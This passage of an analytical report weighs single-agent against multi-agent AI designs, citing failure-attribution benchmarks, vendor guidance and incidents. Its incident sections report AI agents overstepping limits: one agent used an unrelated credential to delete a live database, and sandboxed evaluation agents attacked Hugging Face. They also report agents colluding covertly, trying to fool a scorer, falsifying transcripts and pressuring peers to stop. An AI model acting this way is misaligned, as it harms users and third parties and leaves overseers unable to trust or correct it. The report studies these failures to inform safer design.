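Newer methods do considerably better, and the table shows some of their highest scores. The two figures in each row may come from different methods. The first two rows come from a comparison in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), and the other two from *CoEvo-RSI* (2026).

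| Failure logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, systems generated by an algorithm | 71% | 55% |
| Who&When, systems built by hand | 72% | 29% |
| Who&When Pro, multi-agent runs with planted errors | 69% | 72% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 71% | 38% |

The 55% is from Bakish and colleagues' own method. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, turns the log into a graph that shows where later work inherited something from earlier work. A second agent starts near the visible failure and follows the graph backwards, checking each link against the original log. The method came within three steps of the right answer in 84% of cases, but this does little to narrow the search. Logs in this half of the benchmark average under nine steps, so a window of three steps either side, seven in total, covers most of a typical log.

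Failures are harder to trace in hand-built systems, whose logs average about 52 steps. Five recent models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step that caused the failure in only 3% to 12% of cases when they read these logs directly. Claude Opus 5 found it in 22% of cases by reading the whole log at once.

The scores for inserted errors are probably too optimistic, because inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* is a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This method does make the correct answers very reliable, because the inserted error demonstrably changed the outcome.

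*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. It describes a program that uses no language model and learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the decisive step from the other steps in the same run. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. It also had far fewer failures to learn from in TraceElephant, 218 compared with 6,257, which may explain part of the gap. The scores on natural failures are the better guide for a company investigating its own agents.

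Even those scores need to be compared with a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues that the position of the labelled step is the main confounding factor. If decisive errors usually come early, a method can score well by always guessing an early step. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

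The answer key may also be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that experts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, so some apparent mistakes may be defensible.

### Failures with more than one cause

Experts disagree partly because many failures aren't caused by a single agent. MAST, a widely used classification from 2025, lists 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, based on more than 1,600 traces. It groups them into poor specification of the system, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* summarises MAST as showing that coordination breakdowns and design faults do as much harm as errors by individual models. If the orchestrator never mentions which post the recruiter meant and the database agent never asks, both contribute to the failure, and a log that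 blames only one of them is incomplete. MAST classifies whole runs, so it doesn't help to locate the step where a failure occurred.

Audita allows for several causes. Each message names the earlier messages that it acts on, so the log shows which command led to which. After a failure, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and reruns the events without them to check. The degree of responsibility for a message in the set is

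ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of messages in the set and |W| is the number of other messages that the calculation has to hold fixed. Suppose the messaging agent leaks the applicant list because the orchestrator told it to. Removing either message would have prevented the leak, so each agent has a responsibility of 1. If two messaging agents had each sent the list independently, removing one email would have changed nothing. Both have to go, so each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. The degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1.

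Audita borrows from the law of negligence and finds an agent at fault only if it had a duty, breached it and helped cause the harm. In the leak, the database agent is a cause because the planted sentence came through its report, but it is not at fault if its only duty was to return the records accurately. A checking agent that should have stopped the email but didn't can be at fault, because Audita treats a missing intervention as a possible cause.

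Du and Chen looked for such silences in Who&When. In 108 of the 184 logs (58.7%), a verifier or orchestrator that the experts had not blamed was silent through the decisive error. This is good evidence that blaming one agent often leaves out another that might have caught the error. But Du and Chen inferred the agents' duties from their role names, so some of the silent agents may not have been at fault. A verifier may have had no access to the faulty step, or no instruction to check it.

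They also ran a system in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier answered school maths problems. In 138 of the 145 failures with one inserted fault, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. The paper reports a range of 95% to 98% across its three sets of problems, but its own counts give 91% for one set. The proportion is high largely because the rules gave the aggregator a duty that, if met, would have prevented most of these failures.

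On the same problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that named one culprit. The comparison favours Audita because the correct answers came from its own definition of responsibility. In a separate result, language models given simulated accidents that were nobody's fault blamed someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on a language model to investigate failures.

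Audita's full method needs a system that can rerun events exactly, with fixed models and settings. Hosted models vary in their answers, so with them Audita can only estimate whether removing a message would have helped. The logs in Who&When can't be rerun, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on them. It found the agent responsible for the failure in 40.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the four methods they compared, but it was better than two of the others at finding the step responsible.

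### Cause and authority

A company can know what caused the leak without knowing who authorised it. The planted sentence caused the email, and the orchestrator passed the sentence on. The recruiter authorised only a chat message to Julie. But an administrator had given the messaging agent a tool that can write to any address, and under Muruaga's scheme somebody might also have approved reading records and sending email in the same session. Messages and tool calls alone don't show either decision, so the log also has to record the permission behind each action and who granted it.

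Audita's signatures identify which agent issued a command, and the links between messages show which earlier command the agent was acting on. Neither proves that the agent had the right to issue the command. Audita checks that right against a list of duties and delegations, which people have to write in advance. The finding of fault can depend heavily on how those duties are defined. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each case the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

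Someone can also deliberately make an agent cause harm without the agent being at fault. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker with valid credentials made an agent a full cause of the harm even though it followed every rule. Audita detected the agent's involvement each time and never found it at fault. The database agent is in a similar position when a dishonest applicant plants a sentence in its records.

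Narrow agents make it modestly easier to trace the authority behind an action. If each has its own identity and permissions, the log records which role acted, and the administrator can look up who defined that role. A general agent's actions all appear under one identity, but software could recover most of the same information by attaching the relevant permission to each tool call.

### Tracing built into the text

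Sometimes no log is available. A manager might find a false claim in a report that someone pasted together months ago from several agents' work. Nian and colleagues designed a way to tell from the text alone which agents wrote it.

Each agent has a secret key. As the model writes, software uses the key to make some words slightly more likely than others. The effect is too small for a reader to notice, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor with all the keys checks which one best fits each stretch of text and where the best fit changes.

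With four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Existing watermarking methods, with a separate key for each agent, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking in general. GPT-5-mini, given the text without any marks, reached 19% to 32%.

Nian and colleagues then removed the agents' names from Who&When logs. Without the marks, three standard methods identified the agent responsible for the failure in at most 4% of cases. With the marks, accuracy rose to 21% to 24%, compared with 33% to 54% on intact logs. Identifying which agent wrote a passage is therefore much easier than identifying which agent caused a failure.

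The marks also show which agent worded a passage, not where its information came from. When the orchestrator summarizes the database agent's report, the summary carries the orchestrator's mark, even if the error came from the database agent. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and because the method assumes that agents cooperate, an attacker might remove or forge them. The method requires control over how the model chooses each word, which many companies that rent a model don't have.

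### Harm without a decisive step

All these methods look for one or more faulty steps in a record that somebody holds. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, why there may be no such step or record when agents from different organisations interact. They distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two, a failure can come from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. In open environments, a failure may appear only across a whole population of agents.

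Suppose hundreds of employers use similar recruiting assistants, and each assistant ranks applicants slightly lower for a career gap. People who took time off to care for a relative then get far fewer interviews across the job market. Each employer's log contains small, permitted judgements. Changing any one of them would make almost no difference to the overall harm, so there is no decisive step. Audita excludes this kind of harm because it requires an event that becomes true at a particular time. To detect the pattern, someone would have to compare outcomes across employers, and no employer has the records to do that alone.

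Making each agent inspectable is not enough to make the harm traceable. General agents could produce the same pattern, so dividing work within one company doesn't create this problem.

### One agent's trace against several

The boundaries between agents seem to help an investigator read a log. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text. Claude Sonnet 4 then found 48% of the decisive steps, up from 21%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved almost as much. Claude Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, or three logs out of 125, and became slightly worse at naming the agent. This suggests that stronger models already infer the structure without the grouping. Dividing a general agent's log into stages might help in the same way.

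Dividing work among agents also makes the records harder to read. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, observe that related steps are scattered among different agents' work, and that agents repeat or paraphrase content as they pass it on. But handoffs also give clues about which steps belong together. The paper's method starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details back to earlier steps, so the model doesn't have to read everything in full. In the four main tests, the method was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best alternative and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. Handoff records therefore reduce the work of investigating a divided system, but some of that work is necessary only because the system was divided.

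The closest thing to a direct comparison favours the general agent. *CoEvo-RSI* left single-agent runs out of its Who&When Pro test because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning that existing methods already get almost all of them right. On the multi-agent runs, the best scores were 69% for identifying the responsible agent and 72% for identifying the step. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no figures for the single-agent runs, the two groups may differ in their tasks, and naming the responsible agent is trivial when there is only one. Duan and colleagues' 90.9% doesn't show which kind of system is easier to trace, because only 1,750 of their 6,257 runs came from multi-agent systems. Their method could have found every step in the single-agent runs and as few as 67% in the others.

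None of these studies compares how well people audit one agent's trace with how well they audit several agents' traces, and the claim about tracing depends on that comparison. Researchers could build the recruiting assistant as one agent and as three, using the same model, introduce the same mistakes in both, and give the traces to investigators who don't know the cause. Besides accuracy and speed, they should measure the total time spent investigating failures over, for example, 1,000 requests. If the three-agent assistant's failures took half as long to trace but handoffs made them three times as common, the company would spend 50% more time investigating.

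## What companies that build and run agents report

Companies that publish advice on whether to divide work among agents mostly give reasons rather than measurements, though a company that handles thousands of agent tasks a day could measure whether division helps. AWS and Microsoft, which sell cloud services for running agents, argue for dividing work largely to contain failures and respect security boundaries. Anthropic, which sells models, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent, focus mainly on how well agents do the job, and both warn that dividing it often makes the result worse.

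### AWS: one function per agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the fullest case for narrow agents. *AGENTREL01-BP03 Design specialized agents following actor model principles* describes agents that each have one function, defined input and output formats, and their own memory and permissions. Because the agents exchange messages instead of sharing memory, a crash in one cannot corrupt another.

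AWS suggests testing whether an agent is narrow enough by trying to describe its job in one sentence without the word "and". The database agent passes because it looks up applicant records. The messaging agent fails if the developer writes that it "sends chat messages and email", but passes if the description is "sends messages". The test is useful for thinking about scope, but it doesn't show whether an email tool accepts any address.

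AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* recommends narrow agents because a language model's output is unpredictable, and an agent's scope determines how much of the system that unpredictability can affect. A narrow agent also accepts a small range of inputs, so developers can test it on representative ones before release. Ordinary code can reject a request outside the agent's job before it reaches the model.

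If the recruiting assistant's recipient field accepted only company staff addresses, it would block the dishonest applicant's outside address, but the message text field would still let the planted sentence through.

AWS offers no measurements for any of this, and it overstates one benefit by expecting a failure to stay inside the agent where it occurred. Isolation can contain a crash or a stolen password, but it can't keep a wrong message from spreading to other agents, as the faulty schedule in Zhan and colleagues' smart-home experiment showed.

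AWS also recommends monitoring each agent separately, but this could miss such an error. The database agent might return last year's applicants in the correct format every time, and its compliance rate would be 100%.

### Microsoft: divide at security boundaries

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework, recommends starting with several agents if the job crosses a security or compliance boundary, if separate teams own different parts of it, or if the company expects the system to grow beyond about three to five distinct functions. Otherwise, Microsoft advises testing a single agent first, unless the job is so simple that one agent is the obvious choice.

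Of Microsoft's three reasons for using separate agents, security bears most directly on containment. Its example is separation of duties in finance, where one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. The other two reasons concern the people who maintain the system. Teams that own separate agents can update them without waiting for each other, which is convenient but doesn't make any agent less likely to fail.

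Microsoft also warns that a job with a planner, a reviewer and an executor doesn't necessarily need three agents, because one agent can often switch roles when its prompt changes. Each extra agent adds credentials to manage and another point where data passes between agents, so dividing the work can create security gaps as well as close them. However, a single agent needs permission for everything it might have to do.

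The vendors disagree about which design makes faults easier to trace. AWS expects clear boundaries between agents to make finding faults faster. Microsoft considers a single agent easier to debug, because maintainers don't have to follow interactions between agents or piece together separate logs. Salesforce's *What Is Multi-Agent Orchestration, and When To Build a Super Agent* agrees with AWS and calls debugging an agent that covers too many subjects "a nightmare". Neither AWS nor Microsoft reports how long anyone took to find a fault in either design, so they don't provide the comparison missing from the attribution studies.

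### Anthropic: start with one agent

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, developers often use several agents where one would work better. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate designs and then find that better prompts for a single agent gave equivalent results. In its own tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying context, coordinating and writing summaries for handoffs.

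Anthropic names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than a single agent. One is when part of a job produces a lot of text that is irrelevant to the rest. For example, a support agent diagnosing a fault may have to look up the customer's order, which adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context. A separate agent can read the order and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

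Using several agents also helps when research splits into independent lines, because they can search in parallel and cover more material than would fit in one agent's context. Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness rather than speed, since the extra computation often makes the whole job take longer.

Splitting up an agent can also help when it has too many tools or conflicting instructions. Anthropic says problems start at around 20 tools, and describes an agent with more than 40 tools across three business platforms that often confuses similar operations. Anthropic's concern here is that the agent will pick the wrong tool, so this is not an argument for narrowing permissions to limit the damage an agent can do.

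A single agent can get much of the same benefit from a tool that searches for other tools and loads their descriptions only when needed. Anthropic reports that this cuts token use by up to 85% and improves tool selection. Tool search weakens the accuracy argument for dividing tools among agents, but not the containment argument, because the agent still has permission to use every tool it can find.

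Anthropic gives its own research system as an example of parallel search. A lead agent splits a question into parts and sends other agents to investigate them. The guide calls the gains in accuracy substantial but gives no figure. The newsletter Invenew reports Anthropic's estimate that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Dividing the work therefore multiplies a single agent's token use by a little under four (15/4), not by fifteen as people sometimes say, because the larger figure, as Invenew points out, is a comparison with chat. That is still enough extra computation to explain some of the gain in accuracy, because repeated sampling also improved single agents in the benchmark studies.

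If developers do divide a job, Anthropic advises them to split it by the information each part needs, not by type of work. The agent that writes a software feature should also write the feature's tests, because its context already includes the reasons for each choice. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself.

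A separate checking agent is the main exception, since it may need only the finished product and a list of criteria. Its most significant weakness is that it stops early, approving the work after one or two tests pass. The guide tells developers to explicitly require the full set of tests.

This advice is a little more credible because it goes against Anthropic's immediate interest. The company charges by the token, so customers who follow the advice will pay less. But Anthropic only summarizes what teams discovered from experience, and doesn't list systems or results that an outsider could check.

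Microsoft's and Anthropic's criteria could lead the same company to different designs for the recruiting assistant. The assistant has only a few tools, and each step depends on the one before, so Anthropic's criteria favour a single agent. Confidential records and outside email probably belong on opposite sides of a security boundary, so Microsoft's criteria favour at least two agents. The company could also keep one agent and enforce the boundary in a gateway, as Muruaga did.

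### Cognition: several readers, one writer

Cognition, which makes the software-writing agent Devin, came close to ruling out multi-agent systems in June 2025. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) uses the example of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario, while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

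Sending both agents the original request would prevent the misunderstanding, but their work could still be mismatched because each makes choices about style that the other can't see. Yan therefore recommended that agents share their full histories, and that developers by default rule out designs in which agents act on conflicting decisions. The simplest design that meets both conditions is a single agent that does the steps in order.

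Ten months later, Cognition was running several agents together in its own product. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that this works when only one agent writes and the others contribute advice or criticism. The best evidence comes from an agent that reviews Devin's proposed code changes. It finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security flaws.

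The reviewer does best when it starts with none of Devin's context, which departs from the earlier advice to share everything. Yan gives two explanations. With a short context, the model has less to overlook. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it may question an unsafe instruction that Devin simply followed.

These figures have no comparison group. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, or how many Devin would have found by clearing its own context and rereading the change. Without the second number, it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from a fresh context and how much from a second agent.

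Other arrangements have worked less well. Cognition let a small, cheap model call a larger one when it was stuck, but the small model was poor at recognising when it needed help. This worked better when both models were strong. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other Devins. The managers tended to give over-detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and wrongly treated the other Devins as having the same information they did. Yan calls loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction".

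Yan uses one writer to keep decisions consistent, but the rule also narrows permissions. A reviewer without write access can't damage the code directly, though its comments could still pass a planted instruction to Devin.

### Two operators with opposite experiences

Companies that run divided systems for their own customers report mixed results. Rippling sells software for payroll, IT and other business functions. Its *Stop building AI for perfect conditions* says the company first planned a separate agent for each subject, with a simple router to choose between them. The design "broke immediately" because people didn't ask their questions in the predictable ways it required.

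According to 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, LATAM Airlines has kept its specialist agents. An orchestrator on the airline's website directs six of them and serves 4,000 people a day. The airline has changed the design substantially since launch, and traces helped it find and repair failures. This account comes from a conference held by LangChain, which sells the tracing software that the airline used, and neither company reports how a single agent would have done on the same requests.

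### What operators rely on

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 surveyed systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most of the percentages are based on fewer answers.

In the survey, 13 of the 22 systems with an answer about model use (59%) combined more than one model. This is a poor guide to how many systems use several agents, because a single agent may send easy steps to a cheaper model, and several agents may share one model, as the three in the applicant experiment did.

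In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, people had fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance. An insurance system, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each task but can't change the order. Some systems have more than 20 subtasks. Narrow steps are therefore common, whether or not a separate agent performs each one.

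People also intervene after at most about ten steps in 68% of 60 systems, and after fewer than five in 47%. Sampling error alone could put the 68% figure anywhere from 56% to 80%. These limits date from 2025 and may well have loosened as models improved.

The interviewed teams described four ways of limiting what an agent can do:

| Control | Teams | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent diagnoses a fault and an engineer makes the repair |
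| Sandbox or simulation | 3 | The agent tests code in a copy of the real system |
| A restricted layer over production tools | 1 | The agent sees simplified operations and not the tools behind them |
| The same permissions as the user | 1 | The agent can open only what the employee can |

The team that copies the user's permissions said agents can bypass those permissions when tools and documents have conflicting settings. Operators also limit harm by choosing who sees the output. Of the surveyed systems, 52% serve the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before a customer does. People check the results in 74% of 31 systems.

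All of these controls work on a general agent. The interviews show that deployed systems depend on limited permissions, which supports part of the case for narrow agents, but they contain no evidence that using more agents makes those systems safe.

These reports also don't show how well the controls work. Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached users, but not a matching group of systems that had failed. They recruited many participants through their own professional networks. Companies could decline to take part, and one whose agent had just leaked customer records would have had good reason to do so.

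The study also helps explain why the industry's advice contains so few measurements. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and similar methods. Without such a set, a team can't easily tell whether splitting an agent in two made it more reliable.

### Permissions that are too narrow

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which both narrow and broad permissions caused problems. Agents with narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Most warnings about permissions concern the second problem.

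The account is a Reddit post from January 2026 by the user saurabhjain1592. Jarmak treats it as an anecdote, which can show that a failure happens but not how often. In *Show HN*, a post on Hacker News, a user with the same name promotes AxonFlow, which checks agents' tool calls and enforces policies on them. If both users are the same person, the Reddit poster sells a remedy for the problem described in the post.

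In a second Hacker News post, saurabhjain1592 points out that the right permissions vary by step rather than by agent, so a fixed split between a database agent and a messaging agent is too coarse.

Salesforce reports that builders often give an agent more data than it needs "just to be safe". It also describes agents that pass their tests and then fail in production when they can't open some of the data. Five of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found that older systems and existing security rules restricted what their agents could do or where the agents could be used.

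An agent with too little access is dangerous because it may not detect that information is missing. If the database agent doesn't have access to records of which applicants have withdrawn, it will return a list that looks correct but still includes them. Julie might then invite someone who has taken another job, and the trace would show every agent working correctly.

Jarmak's remedy is to set read and write permissions separately, so that an agent can see enough to reach a sound conclusion but can't act on a bad one without permission. For example, an agent that investigates a failed software release can read the configuration, the logs and the state of the running service, but can't change any of them. If it concludes that the company should restore the previous version, it requests permission for that one operation on that one service, and the permission expires after use.

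Jarmak notes that broad read access carries its own risk, because an agent can disclose anything it can read. Such access therefore suits server logs better than applicants' medical notes. Jarmak also recommends testing permissions by checking that the forbidden action fails, that the approved action works, and that similar destructive actions still fail. This advice is sensible, but the evidence Jarmak found for such containment practices is limited to incident reports and single-company accounts, with no controlled comparison.

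Better records of ordinary failures would help, but even large ones are incomplete. Jarmak cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents. In about 91% of the cases where a misunderstanding visibly ended, the user had explicitly corrected the agent. The study couldn't count errors that users never noticed, and an agent working from partial information is likely to make errors of that kind.

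### Official guidance

In joint guidance issued in May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies warned organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The guidance tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand the agents' autonomy later.

This is not advice to use more agents. CISA attributes the new risks, including privilege escalation and emergent behaviour, partly to connections among agentic systems. The law firm A&O Shearman lists a larger attack surface among the guide's concerns, and each extra agent can add to it. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, from NIST, the American standards institute, proposes sets of security controls for both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

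A recruiting company could follow the agencies' advice on access with one agent that reads only the applicant records it needs and sends messages only to staff. A dozen specialized agents would violate that advice if each had access to the whole database.

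## Incidents with broad agents and with separated agents

Companies rarely publish measurements of how their agents fail, but some failures become public. An incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, and a good investigation can establish how far the damage spread. Incidents can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show whether another design would have done better, because only one was running.

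METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without the number of runs they came from, that count doesn't show how common such incidents are. Public cases also tend to be dramatic, like the one in TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, while an agent that quietly corrupts one record in a thousand is unlikely to make the news.

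### One agent with a broad credential

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder described the incident in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a credential that would let it. In an unrelated file it found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data.

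Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent also had instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, although the rule it quoted afterwards mentions only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent's written explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model composed it after the event. Railway confirmed the deletion (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

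On the Saturday after the deletion, the rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than Crane's post suggests.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every token had full power. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but admits that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because these tokens limited where the holder could act, while Crane wanted one that limited which actions the holder could take.

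| Restriction | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Token for staging only | Yes, but it couldn't have managed the live service's domains |
| Token for the live environment only | Perhaps not, if it still allowed deletions |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes |
| No access to files unrelated to the task | Yes, unless another token was within reach |

None of these restrictions requires a second agent. If PocketOS had used one agent for staging and another for domains on the same computer, the staging agent could have found the same file. Separate agents would have helped only if each had its own files and credentials, and confining a single agent to staging would have given the same protection.

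Railway's main remedy was to make volume deletions by programs reversible. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced the same 48-hour window for programs. This protects customers however many agents they use. In Muruaga's scheme, it would also lower the volume's blast score.

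### Thousands of agents with one task each

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had separated its agents much more carefully. It was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task and its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other.

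About 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway, through a shared package repository, a service from which agents download software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

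Each task told the agent to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the repository and left a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

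The agents soon found a way to get the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and assumed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of them tried to find ways to fool this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

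OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### A shared resource between separate sandboxes

The sandboxes were separate, but the agents inside them could all use a package repository that carried messages. Many tasks required them to install software from it. Wijk and colleagues point out that the minimal permissions for installing packages were also enough for leaving messages, and that the repository was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

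A reviewer who checked one agent at a time could therefore have approved every permission. Parisel's graph of influence would have connected the sandboxes only if the person drawing it knew that the repository could carry text between agents.

OpenAI had several chances to find this out. Agents first left each other notes in the repository during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

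In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that the agents had shared and blocked some known weaknesses. The rebuild erased the old messages, but agents could still use the new repository to communicate. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

A general agent working alone would have had no other agents to write to, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But an agent working alone can also go out of bounds. On May 8, before there was any message board, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking the same repository.

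The missing safeguards also make it hard to blame the incident on how OpenAI divided the work. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than 100-fold.

### Giving up a task for the group

One agent took on much of the role of an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed one. It sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents took charge of the Hugging Face attack and assigned parts of it. The result resembled a system of specialists, but no person had decided which agents could give orders to others.

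OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right to approve the action than it did. The messaging agent in the applicant experiment made a similar mistake with text from the orchestrator.

Some agents also gave up their own tasks for the group by running experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their computing budget left, and pressed those that hesitated. One agent that still had a very large budget first reasoned that stopping would forfeit its chance of success, then agreed to stop.

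Some of the agents' written reasoning describes such choices as altruistic. But several participating agents had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which models learn to delegate work to each other. If so, training models for divided systems can make them look for partners when their developers intended them to work alone.

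More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it. Most messages on the board by then concerned the attack, so the incident is closer to one failure that spread than to 700 independent ones. A few agents left the board after calling the attack unethical.

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that had done so.

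### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed a command or result that differed from what had really happened. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and their reasoning seldom mentioned deceiving people. All the changes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful changes.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found the false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different records, but if they refer to the same ones, OpenAI's is wrong.

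Signing the logs would not have helped, because these results were false before they entered the transcript. To prevent this, software that the agent can't alter would have to run each command as well as record it.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They relied on OpenAI for their data and could not search its systems or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mark.

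Their agreement covered events from June 26 to July 13. It excluded the message boards that appeared during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and remedies worked. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.

The investigators also had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The incident therefore gives little support to the idea that separate agents make failures easy to trace, though a single agent that did as much work would also have left an enormous record.

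OpenAI has since removed the package repository from that research environment. It now requires stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls, and it is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also runs software that monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

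### Commercial agents that can enlist others

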